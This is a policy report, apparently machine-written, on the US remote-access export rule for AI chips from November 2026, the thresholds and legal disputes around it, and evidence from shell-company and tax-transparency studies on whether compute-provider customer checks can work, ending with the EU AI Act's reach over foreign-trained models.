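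Egan and Heim propose combining substantial fines with investigations and rewards for employees who report violations. Heim and colleagues add that the government could license providers and make access to advanced chips depend on following the rules. These measures could make cheating unprofitable, but only if regulators have enough staff to catch it, and BIS already has too few to enforce the hardware controls.

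## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in Malaysia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license for the hardware used for many of these rentals. Its main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, and it works largely by making chip suppliers and data centers find out who their customers are.

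### How renting escaped the controls

The gap goes back to how BIS interpreted the word "export". In January 2009 the bureau advised that renting out computing power over a network fell outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also let people abroad use software on American servers without an export license if they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

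In October 2022, BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to shipments to other countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the wording did not expressly cover a Singaporean company that bought the chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese company.

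The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have narrowed this gap indirectly. It required licenses for chips almost worldwide and also controlled the weights of certain advanced models, so a Chinese company that trained such a model in Malaysia might have needed a license to bring it to China. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the head of BIS told his officials not to enforce the rule.

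In the same month, BIS issued its red-flag warning about AI training for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq, a foreign company that trained models for them could end up on the Entity List if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Parties on that list need a license to receive many US goods. A red flag obliges a supplier to ask questions, but it doesn't rule out all Chinese customers.

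Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of restricted technology through cloud services. BIS supported the bill, and the House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

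BIS issued the rule without the act. Its press release of 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say publicly that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue this one.

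### What section 744.24 requires

The section applies to advanced chips, the servers that contain them and related software and technology. Anyone who exports these items, re-exports them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know the items will be used in a data center that gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

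The 12 million threshold applies to the total TPP of all the chips that restricted companies can use. WilmerHale reads the rule as combining the access of all such companies at a site, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Other law firms describe the threshold as access for "a company" or "an entity", which none of the ten would reach alone. A cautious operator will probably use the combined total.

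BIS also adds together the computing in linked data centers, which are separate sites that share resources and work as a single pool. A provider with 400 H100s for Chinese customers at each of two linked sites must count 800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to restricted companies from the rest. This could reduce the amount that counts, but it would also give those customers smaller clusters.

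The rule also covers some customers from unrestricted countries. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that access is "for" a restricted company if the customer trains models for that company, takes part in training them or supplies models to it. A Singaporean start-up that sells a model to a firm in Shanghai could therefore bring the data center it uses under the rule, even if nobody in China uses the chips.

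A chip supplier is unlikely to know all this unless it asks. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as it did in the KYC proposal of 2024. BIS also requires suppliers to obtain information about how the foreign data center checks its customers, and to find out whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. This requirement is broader than the ultimate-parent test, because a company headquartered in Singapore may have a controlling investor in China.

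Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 chips to a data center in Japan, a destination that would not by itself require a license. The server maker asks the data center who its customers are and records the answer. If the answer shows that a Chinese developer will use 1,500 of the chips, the server maker needs a license. If the data center refuses to answer, or cannot, the server maker must resolve this warning sign before shipping anything. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale go further and describe a presumption that the supplier knows of the forbidden use. A data center can therefore no longer protect a customer by refusing to answer, but it can still give a false answer.

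The duty continues after delivery. If the Japanese data center has no Chinese customers when the chips arrive but signs one a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the data center's owner or operator must get a license. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient about this in advance. Under export licensing, officials normally check a chip once, and it is then used for years, so the continuing duty is the rule's most important addition to the older controls. BIS will depend on the operator to report the change, because no chip crosses a border when a new customer logs in.

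Most of the usual exemptions don't apply. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but under this rule a supplier who knows of the forbidden use can't rely on that exemption. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centers that American companies operate. BIS can also notify a particular company in writing that it needs a license for certain customers or destinations.

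One exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts to show each user. An exporter needs no license if the data center's restricted customers use its chips only for such systems, but the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception does not cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

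This exception is valuable to a company such as ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommendations. It is also hard to police, because a provider generally cannot inspect a customer's code, and the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Even a company that complies with the rule could run its recommendations on exempt chips abroad, freeing other chips for training.

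BIS will review license applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on shipping most of the same chips to China. So BIS may let a Chinese company rent chips that it would not let the company own. This makes some sense, since cutting off a customer's remote access is easier than recovering a chip from China.

Data centers that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and can revise the rule afterward, but the rule applies in the meantime.

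### How much computing the threshold allows

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a provider crosses the threshold of 12 million with 758 of them. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a provider reaches the threshold with roughly 333 chips, or fewer than five racks of 72.

To convert this into a training run, assume that each H100 sustains 40% of its standard 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. In 90 days, 758 of them then perform

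758 × 0.4 × (990 × 10^12) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

The next table compares this with other runs, using figures from earlier sections. The entries for INF Tech and Tencent show what their rented chips could do in 90 days, not what the companies are known to have trained.

| Run | Operations | Multiple of the threshold cluster's 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2, a modest European model | 5.7×10^22 | 0.02 |
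| 758 H100s for 90 days | 2.3×10^24 | 1 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | 1.8×10^25 | 8 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 1.2×10^26 | 50 |
| Grok 4, the largest known run in July 2026 | 5×10^26 | 210 |

A cluster at the threshold, 758 H100s, would take more than fifty years to repeat Grok 4's training, but it is still useful for smaller jobs. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, the cluster would need about 39 days to fine-tune a model that took 10^26 operations to train.

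WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, noting that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed low-volume orders more than twice that size without a license. The threshold covers many customers who are far from developing frontier models. It also covers those who only run finished models, because the section doesn't distinguish between training and inference. For example, the computing used to run an Alibaba chatbot for shoppers in Jakarta could count toward the threshold.

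In return, a low threshold makes it much harder to split up a training run. If the threshold were 10^26 operations at each provider, a developer could spread a run of Grok 4's size over six providers. Under section 744.24, it would need about 215 separate sites, each with 757 H100s, to finish such a run in 90 days. Connecting those sites into one pool would also make them linked data centers. No developer is likely to train a frontier model that way.

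Experiments, fine-tuning and inference are easier to split up, because each job can run on its own small cluster. A company could rent more than 15,000 H100s from twenty unconnected providers without any provider needing a license. The threshold also depends on the speed of the chips, not on how long a customer uses them, so a customer can rent 757 H100s for years. A provider with a Chinese customer on 900 chips can avoid the license requirement by removing 143 of them, so the rule will probably lead to clusters just below the limit.

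### Data centers inside the United States

BIS's wording leaves it unclear whether the rule covers data centers in the United States. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its background section refers to data centers "wherever located". Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) likewise describes the control as applying "anywhere in the world". Read alone, the two broader phrases would include a data center in Virginia.

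The mechanics of the rule suggest that it does not cover data centers in the United States. A license is required only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a country, which the export regulations define as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. None of these happens when an American company sells chips to a data center in Virginia, or when that data center takes on a Chinese tenant. WilmerHale describes the requirement as covering shipments to "any foreign country", and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as applying only to operators at "non-U.S. data centers".

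Section 744.24 therefore very probably leaves out data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese developer could rent computing power in Virginia that it can no longer easily rent in Johor. Other restrictions may still apply, for instance if the customer is under sanctions or the work is for the military, and BIS's 2025 red-flag warning covered providers regardless of location. The Remote Access Security Act would probably let BIS close this route too.

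Few Chinese companies may want to move to American data centers. Tan thought most had chosen other countries because American agencies can more easily monitor computers in the United States, and that reason still applies. If some do move, the US government will be able to send inspectors or demand records without asking another government for help. The provider will earn the same fee with less risk to its supply of chips, and the developer will get the same computing.

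### The dispute over authority

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". The policy is consistent with those controls, because BIS already required a license to supply chips for a company with a Chinese parent, and a company that rents those chips can train the same models as one that owns them. BIS says such models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Lawyers have mainly questioned whether Congress gave BIS the power to impose the control, and whether BIS can claim that much of what it covers was already forbidden.

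BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The new section regulates the hardware according to its use, which export law has long allowed for other goods, and treats a switch to a forbidden use as a transfer. It does not openly regulate cloud services, but WilmerHale objects that BIS still appears to be regulating the service of providing computing power, which BIS had said was outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed a new statute to regulate this service.

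The support for the bill is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agency can believe it has a power and still want Congress to confirm it. A better objection is about whether the act being licensed is an export. A supplier that ships new chips to a data center it knows will serve a Chinese developer is exporting them, and BIS can attach conditions to that export. But when a data center in Malaysia gives a new customer a password, the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner.

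BIS's position seems weakest on services that began before the rule. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day license would lift. BIS warns that operators who continue without a license will "face future export restrictions", and it can refuse them new chips whether or not the existing service is illegal. That threat may be enough to make an operator comply if it needs to replace its machines every few years.

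In its introduction to the rule, BIS says that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" has always covered more than chips delivered to a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says the phrase also covered sales in which a Chinese company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or was the remote user of more than half of a data center's computing power. Suppliers may therefore have been breaking the law for three years without realizing it. BIS advises companies in violation to report themselves.

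As BIS now reads it, this older control has no minimum size but depends on the tenant's share of the data center, while section 744.24 has a minimum size and applies regardless of that share. The table shows how each control applies to a Chinese tenant that did not buy the chips.

| H100s at the site | H100s the tenant uses | License under BIS's reading of the 2023 wording? | License under section 744.24? |
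|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 500 | No | No |

Several law firms doubt that companies could have known this. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". National Law Review says the claim will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, and calls the prohibition retroactive. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access, and Wiley says they did not bar it.

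BIS's reading is plausible in some cases. If a Singaporean company orders 5,000 chips only because ByteDance has agreed to rent all of them, it is fair to say the chips are "for" ByteDance. The 2009 advice concerned the provider's service, whereas the 2023 wording concerns the shipment of chips to the provider, so the two can coexist. The reading is harder to defend for a general cloud provider whose Chinese customers happened to pass 50% one month after the chips arrived.

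BIS's own conduct is also evidence against the claim that a license had been necessary since 2023 whenever a Chinese company was the main tenant. If that were so, BIS would probably have said it in May 2025, when it published a warning about this business. Instead, it told suppliers to look for signs of military use. By then, Chinese companies were leasing data centers across Southeast Asia, and newspapers were reporting it.

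Suppliers that report themselves to BIS may now be confessing to something that was legal, but those that stay silent may face a larger penalty if BIS turns out to be right. The courts are unlikely to settle the question quickly, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions. A company might have to wait for a penalty and then challenge it. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about future rentals, but probably not the argument about 2023.

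### The first weeks

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, and existing services could continue until February. Any effects by then were therefore mostly companies reacting to what they expected to happen.

Lenders reacted early, and the bankers had reason to doubt whether to finance more chips for Aolani. Such a loan depends on years of rent from ByteDance. Aolani may soon need permission to serve ByteDance, and a bank cannot yet know whether BIS will grant it or for how long. The rule could therefore reduce the supply of foreign computing for Chinese companies before BIS refuses any license. It could also free chips for other customers, since the factories and data centers are still operating.

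Early reports also point to delays at two Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot. The rule could plausibly have delayed Moonshot, because the consultant Paul Triolo had named it among the companies that relied more heavily on foreign sites. But AI companies often miss their release dates, and a developer with a disappointing model has a reason to blame the US government. A delay would be better evidence of the rule's effect if the developer had lost access to a particular cluster, but few existing tenants should have lost access yet.

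The same caution applies to the shift toward Huawei. DeepSeek was already working with Huawei's engineers a year before the rule. Other developers may now follow with less choice. Chinese factories would have to supply the chips, and a company that switches has to adapt its software and accept less computing per watt. If Chinese companies buy more Huawei chips in 2027, some of the increase will be due to the rule and some to production that was already growing.

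Some Chinese companies are looking for computing capacity in other countries, as they did after the earlier controls. Moving no longer solves the legal problem, because section 744.24 applies to foreign data centers everywhere. A company that leaves Malaysia for the Gulf can escape the attention now on Malaysian sites, but its new data center operator still has to answer a chip supplier's questions. Moving helps mainly if the operator is willing to lie, owns enough chips to go without new ones for a while, or can buy chips outside American control.

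China has protested, while the governments of Malaysia and Singapore have so far tried to keep their access to chips rather than defend the rental business. Data centers in the two countries have other possible customers, and few of these centers could replace Nvidia as a supplier.

The first substantial evidence should come from the applications for existing services. If BIS approves most, Chinese developers may keep much of their foreign computing, and the US government will gain a list of who uses it. If BIS refuses most, operators will have to give up either those customers or their future supply of American chips. Operators may also decide not to apply, and BIS will then have to find out which of them provide services that need approval.

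## Whether provider checks can match port checks

The November rule relies on companies to identify their customers and turn some of them away. Governments have asked the same of banks and firms that set up companies for about thirty years. Researchers have tested how well those businesses do this, and have tracked what wealthy people did when some tax havens gave up bank secrecy before others. The results are a useful guide to what compute providers could achieve and whether they could match port inspectors.

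### Asking for an untraceable company

A shell company has no real business, but it can open a bank account, sign a contract or rent computing power. Most shell companies are legal and harmless. A shell company helps criminals when nobody can trace it to the people who control it. More than 180 countries have committed to standards that require authorities to be able to find those people, and in practice this depends on the incorporation firms that set up and sell the companies.

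For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested these firms by posing as customers. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 incorporation firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. Almost half the firms were American. They assigned different versions of the email at random, so they could attribute differences in the answers to the wording. In the basic version, the customer lived in a country with little corruption, such as Norway. In other versions, he advised on government contracts in a very corrupt country, worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

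A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo ID. In 48% of replies the firm did not ask for one, and in 22% it asked for no identification at all.

These are shares of replies, and most emails got no reply. Of all emails in the international sample, 8.4% led to an offer of a company without any identity check. A customer would have had to try about 12 firms, on average, to get an untraceable company. Firms rarely stayed silent out of caution. Of those that had ignored every earlier email, more than 90% also ignored a harmless one that only asked whether they were still in business.

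Firms in tax havens did much better than firms in developed countries. The average customer would have had to approach 25 firms in the havens but only eight in developed countries. The United States did not license incorporation firms, while several countries that regulated them had near-perfect records, so supervision seems to have mattered more than a country's wealth.

Most firms took little notice of obvious risks. The customer from the very corrupt country was as likely to get an offer without an identity check as the one from Norway, though an apparent link to terrorism reduced such offers. *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) reports that citing international law made no significant difference. When emails to American firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, which can punish those firms, the share that led to an offer without an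 identity check fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Outside the United States, offering extra money for secrecy cut full compliance from 18.9% to 14.2% of emails.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares these results with a second round of emails sent in 2020 and 2021. Many governments had tightened their laws between the rounds, but the share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% across all first-round emails to 10%. Full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. There is no sign of improvement, though the apparent decline may not be real because the two rounds used different lists of firms.

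Banks were not much better at judging risk. The researchers set up real shell companies and tried to open accounts for them, contacting about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in *Banking bad* that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. The amount of money a customer offered to bring also made little difference, so greed cannot explain much of the result. The researchers suggest that bank staff may just have been following routines.

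A compute provider would probably check a customer more carefully than an incorporation firm would, because an order for 10,000 chips is worth tens of millions of dollars, while an incorporation firm may earn a few hundred from an email inquiry. But the provider would rely on company documents to identify the customer. If a developer can get an untraceable company after a dozen emails, the provider may check every document correctly and still not know whom it is serving.

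### Treaties that left gaps

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) studied how this affected the money held in havens, using confidential records from the Bank for International Settlements of how much residents of each country held in 13 of them.

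They compared deposits before and after a treaty with deposits that no treaty covered:

log(D) = α + βS + γ + θ + ε

D is the amount that residents of one country hold in one haven in a quarter, and S is 1 if the country and the haven have a treaty and 0 if they do not. The constant α sets the starting level, γ accounts for lasting differences between pairs of countries, θ accounts for events that affect everyone, such as the financial crisis, and ε is the remaining variation. The estimate of β was −0.1156, so a treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Some of this money belongs to companies with no taxes to hide. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, their holdings fell by roughly 22%.

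But much of the money went to other havens. Each new treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with that country, but did not raise them in havens that had one. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Total deposits in the havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. Leakage therefore seems to have been close to 100%, although nobody knows how deposits would have changed without the treaties.

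The 12-treaty minimum made this easy. Covering every pairing of a country with a haven would have taken about 11,000 treaties, and almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. In one case that became public, a French heiress had $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts when France and Switzerland agreed to share information. Her wealth manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had such an agreement with France.

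Even where they applied, the treaties were weak, because a government had to name the person it suspected before it could ask for information. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

### When nearly every haven joined

Under the Common Reporting Standard, which most countries began applying in 2017 or 2018, banks identify their foreign customers and report on them every year. The bank's government passes the report to the customer's home country without being asked. More than 100 countries and territories take part, including all the large offshore centers.

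Early studies again looked at bank deposits. Casi, Spengel and Stage, in the March 2020 version of *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, estimated that the standard had reduced deposits in havens by 11.9% by late 2017. Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019), in *Hidden Treasures*, studied a longer period and included earlier schemes for sharing information automatically. They estimated a fall of about 25% and found no significant effect from sharing information only on request.

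Deposit figures cannot show whether people who kept money abroad had started paying tax on it. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, examined this for Denmark by matching tax records to the roughly 650,000 reports that foreign banks send there each year. They estimate that Danes brought home about 40% of the wealth they would otherwise have hidden, and began declaring another 20%. A further 10% remained undeclared, but the tax authority could now find it. Together, these changes closed about 70% of the gap in tax on offshore wealth.

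This is a much better result than that of the 2009 treaties. Wider coverage probably explains part of the improvement, since evaders had fewer places to go. But sharing also became automatic, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed. Denmark also has a capable tax authority, and other countries may make less use of the same reports.

Many banks failed to report, even with so many countries taking part. Boas and colleagues identified Danes who certainly had a foreign account, because they had sent money to or from it in two successive years. The tax authority held a matching report for only 48% of them in 2019. Some reports had arrived but were too vague to match, since the authority could link only 68% of all reports on individuals to a particular person. At that rate, it would have matched about 68% of the group if banks had reported everyone, so the foreign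 bank had apparently sent nothing for (68 − 48) ÷ 68, or about 30%. These people's accounts seem to have been smaller than average, because they held only about 17% of the group's foreign wealth.

Denmark cannot audit a bank in Singapore, and Singapore loses no tax if its banks report Danes' accounts poorly. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) studied how much each country's enforcement matters. According to a summary of the team's findings in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), the amount of money people brought home rose by up to 73% where a haven enforced the standard strongly, but people did not respond where it enforced the standard weakly. A government that joined a scheme for compute checks without supervising its providers might likewise add little to enforcement.

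### Ports and providers on the same tests

| Test | Port inspection | Provider check |
|---|---|---|
| Can a user avoid it? | Rarely for landing fish, but domestic vessels escape the treaty's main checks | Yes, by owning chips |
| How often does it recur? | At each landing | At sign-up, then throughout the rental |
| What can the inspector verify? | The fish on board and the papers, but not directly where the crew caught the fish | Chip-hours and payments, but only partly the real owner or purpose |
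| Who pays for a refusal? | Mainly the vessel's owner | The customer and the provider |
| How many gates are there? | A limited set of designated ports in each country | A few very large providers and many small ones |
| Where do refused users go? | To a port that does not check, at the cost of fuel and time | To a provider that does not check, wherever it is |

Ports do better on most of these tests. Providers' main advantage is that they can watch a customer's use continuously and stop it midway. If a port inspector learns a month after a landing that the vessel's license was false, the catch has probably been eaten. A provider that discovers on day 30 of a 90-day run who its customer really is can still withhold two-thirds of the computing. But a customer that has saved a copy of the unfinished model keeps the work already done, so stopping the run mostly delays it. The length of the delay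 depends on how quickly the customer can find another cluster.

The bank records also give a rough idea of how well providers would identify owners. Parrinello reports that tax authorities in Denmark and Britain could trace only 60% of companies that mainly hold investments to their real owners, far less than for accounts in a person's own name. Anyone renting thousands of chips will almost certainly use a company. However, a provider can question a new customer further and refuse service until it gets answers, which a tax authority reading a foreign bank's report cannot do.

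A provider loses revenue when it refuses a customer, whereas a port inspector earns the same salary either way. The bank experiments suggest that this difference matters less than it might seem, since banks hardly responded to the size of the reward. But mistaken approvals bring in revenue and mistaken refusals lose it, so staff who merely follow a routine will tend to have one that approves customers. In *Global Shell Games*, the threat that worked best came from an authority that could punish the firm at home.

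Provider checks have an advantage, at least for large jobs, because few companies can supply 50,000 linked chips at short notice. Someone who wants to set up a company, by contrast, could try thousands of incorporation firms. Suppose each provider has an 80% chance of identifying a prohibited customer and makes mistakes independently of the others. A customer who tries five providers then has a 67% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). In reality the mistakes would overlap, because a well-prepared front company may fool every provider, while a clumsy one may fool none. Providers could reduce the problem by telling each other whom they have refused, as port states are supposed to do.

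Resellers add many more points where customers have to be checked. The same thing happened under the tax standard. In leaked records that Parrinello describes, a bank on the Isle of Man did not have to report on 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there, because the rules let it leave the reporting to investment funds, company administrators and other small firms. Customers controlled some of these firms and so in effect reported on themselves. Parrinello wants to give the duty back to the banks. The equivalent for compute would be to make the company that operates the chips responsible for knowing who ultimately uses them, even if a reseller signed the contract.

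Refused customers could go elsewhere more easily than refused fishing boats, because distance does little harm to a training run. A July 2026 article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes how spyware companies have set up foreign subsidiaries to get around export controls at home. It warns that customers of AI companies can do the same. OpenAI and Google had legally supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American developers also differed on Hong Kong, where Google allowed use of its services and OpenAI and Anthropic restricted use of theirs.

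This evidence concerns access to finished models, which is easier to split among many accounts than a training run. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude model's abilities through nearly 29 million exchanges. Nobody could assemble a frontier training cluster from 25,000 small accounts. A provider is therefore more likely to notice a prohibited training run than a company selling access to its model is to notice each false account.

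### Why average coverage misleads

Suppose provider checks cover 90% of the world's compute and identify 80% of the prohibited users who encounter them. If those users chose providers at random, the checks would stop 72% of them (0.9 × 0.8). But anyone a provider refuses can try another, and users who know about the checks will start with the providers that don't make them. The table tracks 100 prohibited users, assuming that the uncovered 10% of compute has room for them all.

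| Outcome | Users choose at random and give up if refused | Refused users move to uncovered providers |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 72 | 0 |
| Get past a check | 18 | 18 |
| Use an uncovered provider | 10 | 82 |

The effect of the checks thus falls from 72% to zero, although their coverage and quality have not changed. Something similar happened to the bank treaties of 2009.

Training differs from banking because it needs many chips in one place. A tax evader can put $160 million in any bank that will take it, or divide it among ten. The uncovered 10% of chips could support a large training run only if enough of them were together. Stanford HAI estimates that there are 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so that 10% would be about 1.7 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 160,000 of them for 90 days, if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

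If the 1.7 million uncovered H100-equivalents include a single site with 200,000, and its owner is willing to rent it out, the checks have failed for a training run of that size. If they are spread evenly over a thousand unconnected sites, each site has about 1,700 and would take 23 years to complete the same run. But such a site could repeat the training of EngGPT2, a modest European model, in about a day. So the checks could work well against frontier training and do almost nothing about small models.

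A government concerned about frontier runs should therefore look at the size of the largest site the checks miss, rather than the percentage of compute they cover. A run like Grok 4's needs less than 1% of the world's compute, so even 99% coverage would not rule it out if the rest were in one place. But 80% coverage might be enough if it included every large site. Covering only the large sites is more manageable, but the government still has to find them, and outside researchers have located less than half of global compute. Spreading training over many sites also weakens any threshold based on the size of a single site.

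### Making checks a condition of supply

Officials who license exports check a chip only once, while a provider can monitor the chip's users but may have no reason to turn them away. Governments can combine the two by licensing large chip shipments only to companies that check their customers and report the results. A company that stopped checking would get no more chips. The November rule does part of this by requiring chip suppliers to ask how a data center checks its customers.

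This would give providers a much stronger reason to comply than an ordinary fine. In the earlier example, a $100 million fine outweighed the provider's $13 million profit only if the chance of getting caught was above 13%. Losing access to new chips could cost far more, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a single 100-megawatt data center at around $10 billion. If the loss were only $1 billion, any chance of getting caught above 1.3% would be enough.

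A regulator could also use licensing records to find large sites whose operators should be reporting but aren't. It could compare the large shipments in those records with the list of companies that send in reports, and visit any site that received a shipment but whose operator isn't on the list. This would miss sites with smuggled chips or chips the licensing system never covered.

The United States has already made foreign companies check their customers by placing conditions on access to something valuable. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 told financial institutions abroad to report on their American customers or face a withholding tax. Boas and colleagues say almost all of them agreed, and the reports began in 2015, earlier than under the Common Reporting Standard. A condition on chip supply could likewise apply to a provider in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates before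 its own government passed any law on the subject.

The main objection is that both checks would then depend on US control of the chip supply. If the checks were independent and each caught 80% of prohibited users, together they would miss only 4%. But a data center that can buy equally good chips from a supplier outside US control needs no US license and has no reason to accept the condition, so both checks fail at once. Chinese factories cannot yet supply many such data centers abroad. If that changes, a scheme that had worked well for years could become ineffective within one generation of chips. Providers that already have all the chips they need could ignore it sooner.

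Washington could also weaken the system by removing the condition. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply, and reversed its ban on foreign access to Fable 5 within three weeks. Without the condition, foreign providers would have little reason to keep paying for checks unless their own governments required them.

The tax case also suggests that the country in control may not hold itself to the same standard. The United States collects information on Americans' foreign accounts but has not joined the Common Reporting Standard, and its banks have no equivalent duty to report on foreigners. Beer and colleagues found that deposits from offshore centers into the United States rose after it signed agreements under its own law, and they give this lack of reciprocity as one possible reason. Similarly, the remote access rule very probably leaves out data centers in the United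 States.

None of this is a reason to refuse the combination while the United States still has leverage. A foreign provider that wants Nvidia's next chips has more to lose by ignoring prohibited customers than any bank in these studies did. But port inspections would continue in most of the treaty's 86 members if one lost interest, whereas provider checks that depended only on American licenses could end if Washington changed its policy.

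## Agreements and market rules that follow the activity abroad

Export licenses and provider checks keep prohibited users away from chips. A government can also remove the advantage of training abroad by attaching obligations to the sale of a model or to the company that made it, or by agreeing on a common rule with other governments. If a rule applies wherever training happens, complying with it costs the same after a move, so the developer would save nothing even if chips were as cheap abroad as at home.

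### Selling a model in the European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes this approach to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its *Article 2* covers every provider that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based or where the chips are located. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

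Providers must generally document how they built the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can contest this. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the provider learns that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

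About 3,200 H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days. The 10,000-chip run in the earlier example would use about three times the threshold if its chips were H100s, and Grok 4 used about fifty times the threshold.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, even if little of that turnover comes from Europe. The Commission has no right to enter a data center in Johor, so it depends on the provider's account of the training. But it can test the finished model, which is the same wherever the provider trained it.

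A developer can still avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, and companies do sometimes hold products back. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. In the earlier example, a ban applied to a model that would earn $200 million. If a fifth of those earnings would come from Europe and only Europe bans the model, the developer gives up $40 million and keeps $160 million. It will probably train the model anyway, and the model could still cause harm in Europe. A sales rule therefore works much better for duties that a developer can afford to meet than for a ban on dangerous training.

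The Act also places few limits on a model that its developer uses only internally. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as systems used only for defense or national security. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell in Europe may have duties before release. But a developer in Texas that uses a model only to speed up its own research would probably have none. This gap matters more as developers do more of their work with unreleased models.

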